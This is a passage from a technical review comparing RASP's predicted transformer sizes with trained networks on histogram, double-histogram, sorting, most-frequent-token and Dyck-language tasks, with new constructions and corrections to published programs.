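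The networks trained on reversal failed on strings shorter or longer than those in training. Networks trained only to copy a string, or only to swap its a's and b's, could usually handle shorter strings. On longer strings they tended to stop too early, but their output up to that point was mostly correct, whereas the reversal networks got even the beginning wrong.

Zavoral and colleagues suggest that reversal is harder to extend to new lengths because the correct attention pattern changes with the input's length, and a network trained on a narrow range of lengths may not learn how it changes. They had not yet tested whether a second layer would help. Weiss and colleagues' results with two-layer networks don't show whether it would, because their training data included every length in the test.

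## Do histograms need the heads RASP assigns them?

The histogram program takes one line:

hist = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))

RASP predicts that a histogram needs one layer with one attention head if the input starts with a BOS token. Without BOS, it predicts one layer with two heads, because selector_width needs the second head to correct its count. Trained networks do better with the second head but don't strictly need it, since a wider MLP can take its place.

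Weiss and colleagues trained networks on both versions of the histogram task, using a 26-letter alphabet. With a BOS token, the best of four one-head networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, and no smaller number of heads was available for comparison. Without a BOS token, two-head networks averaged 99.9 per cent and one-head networks averaged 91.9 per cent. This drop is much smaller than the drop for reversal when a layer was removed.

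### The double histogram

The double histogram counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. In "§aaabbccdef", a occurs three times, b and c occur twice, and d, e and f occur once. The answer is therefore 1 at each a, 2 at each b and c, and 3 at d, e and f. The program is:

- hist = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==))
- seen_before = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <), 1) > 0
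- first = not seen_before
- hist2 = selector_width(select(hist, hist, ==) and select(first, True, ==))

The last line counts only first appearances, so that each distinct token counts once. The program produces these values:

| | a | a | a | b | b | c | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **hist** (layer 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **first** (layer 1) | T | F | F | T | F | T | F | T | T | T |
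| **hist2** (layer 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both heads in the first layer compare tokens, but they can't merge because they select different positions. At the second a, for example, the counting head attends to all three a's and §, while the other head attends only to the first a. In the second layer, each b selects the first b and the first c, so the count is 2. No letter selects §, because § has a count of 0 and no letter has that count. This accounts for the program's three heads and its predicted size of (2, 2).

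The trained networks had these average accuracies:

| Size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (2, 2), as predicted | 99.0% |
| (2, 1) | 73.5% |
| (1, 2) | 40.5% |
| (1, 4), with a doubled embedding | 83.5% |

These numbers seem to support the prediction, since every smaller size did much worse. But a different program, which isn't in the 2021 paper, needs only one head per layer. If k distinct letters each occur c times, they fill kc positions. The second layer can therefore count every position with the same count, repeats included, and divide by that count:

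hist2 = selector_width(select(hist, hist, ==)) / hist

In the example, four positions have a count of 2, and 4/2 = 2 is the right answer for b and c. This program doesn't need to find first appearances, so its size is (2, 1). By a rough count, it needs about 200 hidden units in the first MLP and 100 in the second, and Weiss and colleagues' networks had 512 in each. So a solution with one head per layer exists, and the 73.5 per cent average shows that training usually failed to find it.

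Depth alone also doesn't easily explain the one-layer results. One layer with four heads did better than two layers with one head each, even though a single layer can't use one count to compute another. To see what a single layer can do, we need a way of counting that relies less on attention.

### Two ways to count

Behrens and colleagues studied the ordinary histogram in networks with one layer and one head. Each input had 10 symbols from an alphabet of 32, sampled so that high counts were about as common as low ones. The networks had no position embeddings. They varied the embedding width d and the number p of hidden units in the MLP, each from 1 to 128, and trained five networks for every combination. Each network trained for 500 epochs, with 10,000 new inputs per epoch.

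They also varied how the network mixes information between positions. Some networks used ordinary attention, with or without a BOS token. Others used a table of weights that was learned during training and didn't depend on the input. They tested each kind with and without softmax. The results fit two strategies, which they call relation-based and inventory-based counting.

**Relation-based counting** uses attention to compare tokens, as RASP's program does. In their hand-built network with softmax, each symbol is a one-hot vector and § is the sum of all 32. The dot product of a symbol with § is then 1, the same as its dot product with another copy of itself. For a symbol that occurs w times, the weight on § is

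e / ((w + 1)e + 10 − w)

The weight on § falls from 0.188 for a count of 1 to 0.168 for a count of 2, and reaches 0.091 for a count of 10. A low temperature isn't necessary, because with a fixed input length this weight depends only on the count, even though other symbols also get some attention. A single hidden unit can therefore extract the count from this one number. Trained networks with a BOS token reached or came close to 100 per cent accuracy whenever d was above 32.

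**Inventory-based counting** compares symbols in the MLP. The attention step averages all the one-hot vectors, which gives every position the share of each symbol in the input. For "aabc" the shares are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The residual connection adds the position's own one-hot vector, so the sum at each "a" is (1.5, 0.25, 0.25). The MLP has one hidden unit per symbol. Each unit subtracts 1 from its entry and applies ReLU, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0), the share of the position's own symbol. Multiplying by the length gives the count, 2.

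This strategy needs at least as many hidden units as there are symbols, but its attention step does not need to compare tokens. One trained network with fixed mixing weights reached 100 per cent accuracy with d = p = 64. It gave each position a weight of about 0.16 on itself and 0.09 on every other position, whatever the symbols were. When Behrens and colleagues fed its MLP artificial mixtures of three symbols, the predicted count depended mainly on how much of the mixture was the symbol they had placed in the residual stream.

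A network with a BOS token and a wide MLP could use either strategy. The weights of such networks didn't show which one the networks had learned, and Behrens and colleagues suggest that some may combine the two.

### One hidden unit fails without BOS

Without a BOS token, the trained networks with softmax came close to 100 per cent accuracy only once both d and p reached about 32, even though ordinary attention still compares tokens and so might be expected to support relation-based counting. Behrens and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation. A single hidden unit can count every symbol only if the symbols share some component that the unit can measure, but averaging leaves a shared component unchanged, whatever the count.

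We can turn this into a proof for their setup, where the head averages the embeddings directly. A single hidden unit assigns each symbol a number u. At each position, its input is the number for that position's symbol plus a weighted average of the numbers for all the symbols in the sequence, ignoring a constant that makes no difference. If the sequence is ten copies of one symbol, the total is 2u, whatever the attention weights. The output layer has to map all 32 of these totals to a count of 10.

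If we replace some copies of the symbol with the smallest u with other symbols, the total at each remaining copy stays between twice the smallest u and twice the largest. The output layer scores each possible count with a straight-line function of the hidden unit and picks the highest, so each count is chosen on a single interval. Since the lowest and highest totals both produce the answer 10, every total between them does too, and the network gets the new input wrong whatever its embeddings and attention scores.

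Without softmax, one hidden unit is enough again, even with no BOS token. In another hand-built network, Behrens and colleagues add the same vector to every symbol's embedding, which gives matching symbols a score of 35 and different symbols a score of 34. The scores aren't normalised, so over 10 positions the shared component adds up to 341 plus the count, and the hidden unit subtracts the 341.

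### Replacing a head with hidden units

Weiss and colleagues write that counting without a neutral position such as § requires an additional head. Behrens and colleagues' results show that the extra head isn't needed if the MLP has a hidden unit for each symbol. But their inputs all had the same length, so their networks could turn a symbol's share of the input into a count by multiplying by 10. Weiss and colleagues' inputs varied in length, so shares alone weren't enough.

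One head can solve this too, because along with the one-hot letters it can average the marker for position 0, which gives 1/n for an input of n letters. The following construction extends Behrens and colleagues' method to inputs of varying length, and isn't in either paper. An MLP with 26 hidden units first finds the share of the position's own letter, c/n, where c is the correct count. The output layer then gives each possible count k the score

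k × (c/n) − (k²/2) × (1/n) = (kc − k²/2) / n

The score for a candidate count k is highest when k equals the true count c. At an a in "abaa", for instance, the share is 3/4 and 1/n is 1/4, so the counts 2, 3 and 4 score 1, 1.125 and 1. For 100 letters, the true count scores only 0.005 higher than the counts next to it, but larger weights can increase this difference.

The whole construction fits easily into the single-head networks that Weiss and colleagues trained, so their 91.9 per cent average is a result of training, not a limit of one head. Networks can also get stuck partway through training. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to write out the counts for 16 symbols, and early in training nearly all its outputs were repetitions.

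RASP can also express inventory-based counting. The program needs one aggregate for each letter and one for the length, and all 27 average over the whole input. They share a selector, so they merge into one head, and the predicted size is (1, 1) without a BOS token. The prediction of two heads therefore came from the choice of program rather than from RASP itself. But the one-head program has to list the alphabet in advance, and its MLP grows with the vocabulary, which (L, H) doesn't measure. A vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 50,000 hidden units, while the second head in the original program stays the same size for any vocabulary.

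The same approach reduces the double histogram to one layer and one head. Once every position holds the share of every letter, an MLP can compare the share of the position's own letter with each of the other 25. Each comparison takes three hidden units, like the equality test for letters described earlier. The MLP needs a separate set of comparisons for each letter the position might hold, so there are 3 × 26 × 25 = 1,950 units, nearly four times as many as Weiss and colleagues' networks had. A smaller version may exist. This construction makes the 83.5 per cent average for one layer with four heads less surprising, although it doesn't show what method those networks used.

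There is a limit to how small a single layer can be. Yehudai and colleagues consider the task of finding how often the most frequent token occurs. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this only if

d × h × b ≥ C × min(m, n)

where d is the embedding width, h the number of heads, b the number of bits per number, m the vocabulary size, n the input length and C a constant. The proof splits the input between two people, who each hold a set of tokens. The most frequent token occurs twice if their sets overlap and once if they don't. To find out which, they have to exchange at least as many bits as there are possible elements, and the attention heads are the only channel between the two halves.

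The argument also covers the double histogram if the input includes one more token that neither person has. The double histogram at that token is the number of distinct tokens that occur once, which is lower if the sets overlap. Heads, width and precision are interchangeable under this bound. For 26 letters and an embedding width of 256, the bound is far from ruling out a single head.

### How many hidden units does the final count need?

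Behrens and colleagues' single hidden unit seems to conflict with Yehudai and colleagues' proof that the MLP's width must grow with the input length.

The two results concern different outputs. Yehudai and colleagues' MLP has to return the count as a number, so its output must follow the curve 1/x. Behrens and colleagues' network only has to choose the right count from a list. Its output layer computes a score for each count as a linear function of the hidden unit's value. Linear functions with different slopes and offsets can each be highest on a different interval, so the output layer can match any number of values to the right counts. This works when the count is the network's final answer, as in the histogram. In the double histogram, the first count isn't the final answer, because the next layer has to use it as a key and a query.

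### Embeddings narrower than the alphabet

Both strategies are simplest when every symbol has its own dimension. With fewer dimensions than symbols, some embeddings must overlap, and overlapping symbols add a little to each other's apparent counts. Small overlaps are harmless because counts are whole numbers, so a total of 3.2 can be rounded to 3.

Behrens and colleagues worked out how many dimensions are enough for T symbols and inputs of length L:

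| Mixing | Hidden units | Sufficient width | For T = 32, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | T | T(2L − 3)² / (T − 1 + (2L − 3)²) | 29 |
| Attention without softmax | 1 | the same, plus 1 | 30 |
| Attention without softmax | T | T(L − 1) / (T + L − 2) | 8 |
| Softmax with BOS | 1 | log₂(T + 1) + 2 | 8 |

The fractions and the logarithm are rounded up to whole numbers. The paper gives 7 for the last two rows, but its formulas give 8. The first of these rows comes to 7.2 before rounding, and the second to 6 + 2.

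The first three rows also assume that the embeddings overlap as little as mathematically possible. Behrens and colleagues couldn't construct such embeddings for widths of 29 and 30. For the third row, the smallest width they achieved was 12.

Softmax saves so much width because a low temperature suppresses near misses, as in the narrow heads described earlier. Here each symbol can be stored as a binary number. The narrowest trained networks that solved the task had about the width in the last row. With even lower temperatures, four dimensions are enough in principle, but no trained network solved the task with so few. Training was also harder on longer inputs, and with 30 symbols per input, accuracy was much worse even where a solution exists in theory.

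Yehudai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the narrower task of counting how often the last token appears. Inventory-based counting works at any length if the embedding has a dimension for each token. But when the vocabulary is at least twice the embedding width, some pair of embeddings must overlap enough to cause large errors on long inputs. With 128 tokens in 64 dimensions, some pair has a dot product of at least 0.089 in absolute value. On an input with 50 copies of each token in that pair, the inventory is off by more than 4.

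They also prove a bound that applies to any fixed number of layers. On some input with N copies of one token followed by a last token, the error is at least

N/2 − KR / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where R is the maximum length of an embedding vector and K limits how much the network can magnify small differences. The idea is that many tokens in few dimensions must include two with nearly identical embeddings, which the network can't tell apart without large weights. The paper says that m^(1/d) approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows. In fact it increases when d is fixed, which makes the second term shrink and the guaranteed error approach N/2.

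This bound matters only for very narrow networks. The proof shows that the closest two embeddings are at most 2R / (m^(1/d) − 1) apart, which is informative only when it is less than 2R, the distance between opposite points on the sphere. That requires d to be less than log₂ m, or about 16 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Language models are far wider, so the theorem doesn't explain their counting errors.

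Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64 on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Their abstract describes a strict drop in performance where the vocabulary exceeds the width, but their detailed results show a steady decline. Wider embeddings, extra layers and extra heads delay this decline. Relation-based counting should still be possible when the vocabulary exceeds the width, so the decline suggests training does not reliably find that solution. Each network trained for only 3,000 steps, and longer training might have changed the result.

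### Checking learned programs on every input

Friedman and colleagues trained their convertible transformers on both tasks, using inputs of up to eight tokens. Their best histogram model had one layer and four heads and reached 100 per cent accuracy. For the double histogram, their best model had three layers and four heads and reached 98.4 per cent. These models can't test RASP's head counts, because some of their heads add up the selected values instead of averaging them, so one head can count without a BOS token or a correction.

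A histogram program can get a perfect test score and still make mistakes. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained Transformer Programs on inputs of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six. One histogram program got every test input right but returned 6 for seven copies of the symbol 4. Its attention head had correctly counted seven, but no training example had contained a count of seven, so the output layer had no label for it.

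Lee and colleagues then added examples with counts of six and seven and trained five new models. Each was correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

The double histogram was much less reliable. After similar changes to the training data, all five models got more than 99.89 per cent of whole sequences right at some point in training, while their heads could still blend several choices. Training then gradually forced each choice to be all or nothing, as the conversion to Python requires, and four of the five models lost accuracy. Final scores ranged from 32 to 100 per cent. The models differed only in their random starting points, so a low score for one of them is weak evidence that it was too small.

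## Does sorting need two layers?

RASP's sorting program needs two layers. The first works out where each token belongs, and the second moves it there. But a single layer can sort the sequence if the alphabet is small enough for the network to count how often each symbol occurs.

### Counting the smaller tokens

The program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token. That count is the token's position in the sorted list:

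- smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <) or (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
- target = selector_width(smaller)
- sort = aggregate(select(target, indices, ==), tokens)

The second half of the first line breaks ties. Without it, two equal tokens would get the same target and the next position would receive nothing, so each token also counts the equal tokens before it. On "bcab", the program produces these values:

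| | b (0) | c (1) | a (2) | b (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller letters** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Equal letters before it** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Target** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Output at this position** | a | b | b | c |

In the last step, each position selects the letter whose computed target matches its own position number. The targets are therefore the keys, and the plain position numbers are the queries. In reversal, the computed numbers were the queries, because each position computed where to look.

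selector_width contains an aggregate at level 1, and the final aggregate uses its result, so it is at level 2. With a BOS token, selector_width takes one head, which gives a predicted size of (2, 1).

### The cost of breaking ties

The tie-break joins two selectors with "or", which one head usually can't do, and a first-layer head can't do it here either. In "aba", a head attending from the middle b must give both a's equal weight, so the first and third positions must contribute equally to the scores. In "bbb", it must select the first b and ignore the third, but their scores are equal because the letters also match.

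A second head solves the problem. One head counts the smaller letters, and the other counts the equal letters that come earlier. No letter belongs to both groups, so the MLP can add the two counts. The size is then (2, 2).

Lindner and colleagues avoid the "or" by making all the keys different before comparing them. In the program library that DeepMind published with Tracr, the sorting program adds a fraction of the position number to each key. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, "bcab" has the keys 2, 3, 1 and 2. Adding 0, 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4 turns them into 2, 3.25, 1.5 and 2.75, which have no ties and are still in the right order. (The listing printed in the Tracr paper adds the whole position number and then divides the sum, which makes the keys of [2, 1] equal.)

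Computing new keys from the symbols and positions before sorting takes three layers. The first attention sublayer does nothing, the first MLP computes the keys, and the other two layers sort them. Tracr's heads need one-hot keys, which an MLP has to produce. If a single number were enough, an embedding could supply the sum, because addition is linear. With 100 symbols and 100 positions, there are 10,000 possible keys.

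A real transformer can get back to (2, 1) by leaving the ties in place, though neither paper gives this solution. The first layer counts only strictly smaller letters, so both b's in "bcab" have a target of 1. In the second layer, position i attends to the highest target that is at most i. No letter has a target of 2, so position 2 attends to the two b's and averages them, which gives b. Softmax can express this preference for the highest target, which RASP's select can't. The method works only when tied items have the same value, as they do when the tokens are their own sort keys.

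### One layer does almost as well

Weiss and colleagues tested sorting with a BOS token and an alphabet of 100. Unlike reversal, it hardly suffered from losing a layer:

| Size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (2, 1), as predicted | 99.8% |
| (1, 1) | 99.0% |
| (1, 2), with a doubled embedding | 99.9% |

The single-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues concluded that they were effectively running a bucket sort, which puts items into one bucket per symbol and then empties the buckets in order. The counts come from uniform attention, as in inventory-based counting. For "bcab" and a three-letter alphabet, the network gets:

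| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the input** | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| **Count** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Letters up to and including this one** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Output positions** | 0 | 1, 2 | 3 |

Each position outputs the first letter whose running total is greater than the position number. At position 2, the total for a is too small, but the total for b is 3, so the output is b. The output layer can write any letter at any position, so no letter has to move.

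RASP can also express this method, with a predicted size of (1, 1). As with histograms, the larger prediction came from the choice of program.

The MLP has to compare every running total with the position number. Two hidden units per letter can do this. If C is the running total for a letter and i is the position number, then

ReLU(C − i) − ReLU(C − i − 1)

is 1 when C is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The output layer picks the letter where this value first changes from 0 to 1. An alphabet of 100 takes 200 hidden units, and the networks in the experiment had 512.

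However, the head supplies C/n rather than C, and the input length n varies, so the MLP would have to multiply i by 1/n to compare C/n with i/n. The head can avoid this multiplication by giving § more attention at later positions. If § gets i + ½ times the weight of a letter, the head's output contains C/(n + i + ½) and (i + ½)/(n + i + ½). These have the same denominator, so their difference has the right sign for any n. For inputs of up to 100 letters, the difference has a magnitude of at least about 0.0025, so the MLP needs weights of around 400 to turn it into a clear yes or no.

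The alphabet has to be bounded because the residual stream must hold a separate count for each symbol. An embedding width of 256 is enough for 100 letters but not for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Weiss and colleagues say their two-layer program works for any alphabet if the embeddings are stable enough. In practice it has a similar limit, because its "smaller than" selector needs wide key vectors.

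### A trained network that sorts by counting

Weiss and colleagues inferred the bucket sort from attention patterns, without tracing the rest of the computation. Qi and Zhong traced the computation in a smaller network for a bootcamp project in January 2023. Their network had one layer, one head and no MLP, and it sorted lists of one to ten digits in place, with duplicates allowed. After training, it sorted all but two of a million extra test lists correctly.

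They found that the network computes a score for every possible output digit x at every position k:

f_k(x) = (k + ½)x + Σ min(0, a_j − x)

The sum runs over the digits a_j in the input, and the highest-scoring x is the output. To see why this works, compare the scores for x and x + 1. Moving up by one adds k + ½ and subtracts 1 for every input digit that is no larger than x. The score therefore keeps rising until more than k input digits are no larger than x, and it peaks at the digit that belongs in position k. This is the running total from the bucket sort again. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, the scores for "bcab" are:

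| | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position 0** | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | a |
| **Position 1** | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | b |
| **Position 2** | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | b |
| **Position 3** | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | c |

The head attended about equally to the digits 0 to 8, which produces the sum, and each digit's contribution to the output scores had the expected bent-line shape. Attention to the BOS token relative to those digits grew steadily with the position number, which supplies the (k + ½)x term. The digit 9 got less attention, but it adds nothing to the sum because no output digit is larger. Unlike the others, the first output position seemed to find the smallest digit directly by attending more to small digits.

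This is much stronger evidence than an attention map, because the weights account for the output scores as well as the attention. It also means sorting ten digits doesn't need a second layer or an MLP. The two failures were on lists made almost entirely of 9s. For instance, the network sorted one 0 and seven 9s into a list that began 0, 5, 9.

### Where one layer runs out

For an unlimited alphabet, one layer of any fixed width isn't enough. The following argument is new but resembles Yehudai and colleagues' argument for the most frequent token. Suppose the first half of an input of n numbers is arbitrary, and the second half contains only copies of two numbers, one smaller than everything in the first half and one larger. The first number of the second half is always the small one, and we consider the output at that position.

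If the second half contains k small numbers, the correct output is the kth largest number from the first half. Changing the second half can therefore make any number from the first half the correct output at this position. But the information a first-layer head draws from the first half can't depend on these changes, because its query comes only from the position's own token, which stays the same. The heads therefore have to pass on the whole first half, in sorted order or some equivalent form.

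With 100 letters and an alphabet of 100, that takes only about 132 bits, so 256 numbers are more than enough. With longer lists and larger alphabets, the number of bits needed grows without limit. This argument doesn't apply to two layers, because the positions in the first half can receive information about the second half before they send anything. That doesn't prove that two layers of fixed width are enough, since the comparisons in the first layer also need wide keys.

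Published lower bounds on depth concern tasks other than sorting. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token after it. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a similar gap between L and L + 1 layers for a task that applies several functions in sequence. In both tasks, one lookup determines where to look next. Sorting a bounded alphabet has no such chain of lookups, which is why uniform attention can replace the lookup.

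Checking whether a list is sorted can take more heads than sorting it. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026) proves that one layer with two heads can check whether a string of bits is in order, but one head isn't enough. One head finds the last 0 and the other finds the first 1, and the string is in order if that 0 comes before that 1. A single head can sort the bits because it only needs to count the 0s.

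### Sorting one number at a time

Most recent studies of transformers trained to sort use a different task. The model reads a list and a separator, then writes the sorted list one number per forward pass. If the numbers are all different, it only has to find the smallest input number larger than the one it just wrote, which requires no counting.

One layer can sort a list. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a network with one layer, two heads and no MLPs on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Its heads attend most to the next larger number and copy it to the output. During training, the heads usually divided the range of numbers between them, each copying numbers from different parts of it. When the training lists had smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers, one head instead learned to suppress copying, which made the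 network assign higher probability to its correct answers.

Duplicates break the next-larger method, because the next number may equal the last one. Qi and Zhong also trained a network to write out sorted lists with duplicates, and it got 98.6 per cent of random lists right. It seemed to mix the next-larger method with counting. When they stopped its queries from depending on the number it had just written, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. They suggest that the next-larger method is easier to start learning and interferes with counting, the better method.

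*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks given a second layer use it. The networks had one head per layer and no position encodings, and most were trained on lists of 16 different numbers. All of them learned to sort random lists of that length perfectly. When the researchers then removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list correctly, while others got almost none right. The networks differed only in their starting weights, and changing the scale of those weights in each layer could steer a network towards either solution.

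Only the networks that used both layers also sorted longer lists almost perfectly. Longer lists from the same range have smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. One-layer solutions failed on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, but random training lists rarely contain such runs. In the two-layer solutions, the first layer handled most of the small gaps and the second handled most of the large ones. For medium gaps, the first layer seemed to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. At average gaps, the second layer attended to the correct number 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the first.

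These networks are a reason for caution about the 2021 result, even though they don't run RASP's program and they make another pass through all their layers for each number they output. Weiss and colleagues tested their one-layer networks on random lists of the same lengths as in training, and Gatmiry and colleagues' one-layer solutions also looked perfect on such lists. But a second layer doesn't always help with longer lists. When the task was to find the smallest number, the one-layer solutions did better on them.

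### Does sparse attention lose the ability to sort?

Weiss and colleagues also used the sorting program to argue about sparse attention. Standard attention compares all n² pairs of positions, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs, so many designs compare only some of the pairs. Sorting needs on the order of n log n operations, and a RASP program can sort, so they concluded that any design limited to the order of n log n pairs must lose some expressive power.

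The conclusion doesn't follow. The n log n bound applies to algorithms that sort by comparing pairs of items. There are n! possible orders and each comparison has two outcomes, so sorting 1,000 different items takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. The bound could rule out a method that makes far fewer comparisons, but not one that makes about n log n (roughly 10,000).

The bound also doesn't apply to bucket sort, which never compares two items. With a bounded alphabet, about 2n pairs are enough. In one layer, § attends to every position and collects the share of each letter. In the next, every position attends to § and reads those shares. Some sparse designs already include a token like § that can exchange information with the whole input. If the alphabet is unlimited, § can't hold all the counts, so a version of the claim may still be true. Proving it would require a limit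 on how much information can pass between positions, because the MLPs can also make comparisons.

Some sparse designs do lose power, but the loss depends on which pairs they allow as well as how many. The second head in the reversal program uses only n pairs, one for each position. But if each position can attend only to its 10 nearest neighbours on either side, three layers can't carry a letter more than 30 places, so the network can't reverse or sort a list of 100 letters.

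### Listing tokens by frequency

The most-freq task combines sorting with histograms. The output lists each distinct token once, from most to least frequent, and fills the remaining positions with §. Tokens with equal counts stay in the order they first appeared. For "§abbccddd", the output is "§dbca§§§§".

The program counts each token and finds its first appearance, just as the double histogram does. It then gives every position a key, replaces repeated tokens with §, and sorts the results by key. The listing printed in the 2021 paper computes the key as the token's count, minus 20,000 if the token has appeared before. But the sorting program puts small keys first, so this gives the wrong order:

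| | a | b | b | c | c | d | d | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Count** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Value to sort** | a | b | § | c | § | d | § | § |
| **Printed key** | 1 | 2 | −19,998 | 2 | −19,998 | 3 | −19,997 | −19,997 |
| **Corrected key** | −1 | −2 | 19,998 | −2 | 19,998 | −3 | 19,997 | 19,997 |

With the printed keys, the padding comes first and the letters follow in ascending order of frequency, which gives "§§§§§abcd". Reversing the sign of every key fixes both problems:

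keys = 20,000 × indicator(not first) − freq

The program now returns "§dbca§§§§", and b still comes before c because the tie-break hasn't changed. DeepMind's library makes the same correction in a simpler program that keeps the repeated tokens. It multiplies the counts by −1 before sorting. The mistake probably didn't affect the experiments, because their code, tech-srl's *rasp-exps* (2021), defines the training tasks separately from the RASP programs.

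Counting and finding first appearances take two heads in the first layer. Sorting adds two more layers with one head each, so the predicted size is (3, 2). Ties are less of a problem here than in plain sorting, because the first layer's MLP can add a fraction of the position number to each key without an extra layer.

Most-freq had the lowest accuracy of all the tasks at its predicted size:

| Size | Average accuracy |
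|---|---|
| (3, 2), as predicted | 93.9% |
| (3, 1) | 92.1% |
| (2, 2) | 84.0% |
| (2, 4), with a doubled embedding | 90.2% |

Much of the correct output is padding, so these percentages are less impressive than they look. For random inputs of up to 100 letters from an alphabet of 26, a network that wrote only § would be right at roughly 60 per cent of positions. If the trained networks made all their mistakes on letters, the (3, 2) networks got about 84 per cent of the letters right and the (2, 2) networks about 58 per cent.

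The best of the four (3, 2) networks reached only 96.0 per cent, but a network of the same size reached 99.9 per cent with attention supervision and longer training, so size isn't the obstacle. These results therefore partly reflect how hard the task is to learn, and the drop to 84.0 per cent doesn't prove that the task needs three layers.

A two-layer RASP program can do this sort for a fixed alphabet, although it isn't in the 2021 paper. One head in the first layer marks each letter's first appearance. In the second layer, a head with uniform attention collects each letter's share of the input and the position where it first appeared. An elementwise operation then ranks the letters and picks the right one for each position. The predicted size is (2, 1), but a single MLP would have to rank 26 letters by two criteria at once, and the prediction doesn't include the number of hidden units that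 would take.

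## How many layers do Dyck languages take?

A Dyck language is a set of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket and Dyck-k has k kinds. "([])" belongs to Dyck-2, but "([)]" doesn't, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. RASP can check Dyck-1 in two layers. For any larger k it needs four layers, or three with an operation that Weiss and colleagues proposed adding to RASP.

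Shuffle-Dyck is a looser relative in which each kind of bracket only has to balance separately, so "([)]" passes.

The 2021 experiments used a labelling version of these problems, called the PTF task. The network labels each position T if the string up to that point is balanced, P if further brackets could still balance it, and F if nothing can. For "()())" the labels are PTPTF. Once a label is F, all later ones are F too, so a label can depend on a mistake far back in the string.

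### Balancing each kind separately

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, built a transformer that recognizes Shuffle-Dyck by tracking a running balance, openers minus closers, for each kind of bracket. Each kind gets two slots in the residual stream. An opener writes +1 and −1 into them, and a closer writes −1 and +1. One head attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, so after i tokens the slots hold the balance divided by i and the negative of that number. ReLU then sets any negative value to zero. After "())" the slots hold −1/3 and 1/3, and the 1/3 that remains in the second slot shows that there are too many closers. The transformer accepts a string if no balance ever goes negative and every balance ends at zero.

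The RASP version for two kinds computes the same fractions in its first layer. In the second layer, one head checks for a negative balance anywhere in the string, and another copies the final balance check from the last position to all the others. Weiss and colleagues give the size as two layers with three heads in total, matching the hand-built transformer. But the copying head needs the input's length to find the last position, and computing the length takes another head in the first layer, so the total is four by their own counting rules. The predicted size is (2, 2) either way. It drops to (2, 1) if we read the answer only at the last position, which needs neither the copying head nor the length. The comparison with the hand-built transformer is also loose, since the proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues describes the second layer in one sentence and doesn't give its number of heads.

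Tracr's paper contains a program called dyck-n, which Lindner and colleagues describe as checking whether n types of parentheses are balanced. It only checks that no kind's running balance is ever negative and that all of them end at zero. On "([)]" it computes:

| | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round balance ÷ tokens so far** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Square balance ÷ tokens so far** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

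The program accepts this string because it doesn't check whether different kinds of brackets nest correctly. It therefore recognises Shuffle-Dyck, which is the same as Dyck only when there is one kind of bracket. Lindner and colleagues write that they compiled programs for every task in the 2021 paper, but this is the only bracket checker in their paper.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained small transformers on Shuffle-Dyck-2 and found that one layer with one head was enough. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, the networks without position encodings handled every test string of up to 100 tokens perfectly, and 93.0 per cent of those with 101 to 150. In one network they inspected, attention was uniform, and the head's outputs correlated at about 0.99 with the balance divided by the length.

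One layer was enough because the task was easier. These networks processed only legal strings, so they didn't need to detect earlier errors. Their task was to predict which brackets could come next, which depends only on the current balances. Many of the conflicting layer counts for Dyck languages arise because some results are for predicting the next bracket and others are for checking whether an arbitrary string is legal.

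### One kind of bracket in two layers

The Dyck-1 program uses a helper function, num_prevs, which counts how many positions so far meet a condition.

- balance = num_prevs(tokens == "(") − num_prevs(tokens == ")")
- had_negative = num_prevs(balance < 0) > 0
- label = F if had_negative, otherwise T if balance == 0, otherwise P

On "())(" it gives:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balance** (layer 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
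| **Negative balances so far** (layer 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Label** | P | T | F | F |

The final balance is 0, as it is for "()()", so the final balance alone isn't enough to detect the mistake. A head in the second layer has to check earlier positions for it. Openers and closers share a selector, so one head counts both, and the predicted size is (2, 1).

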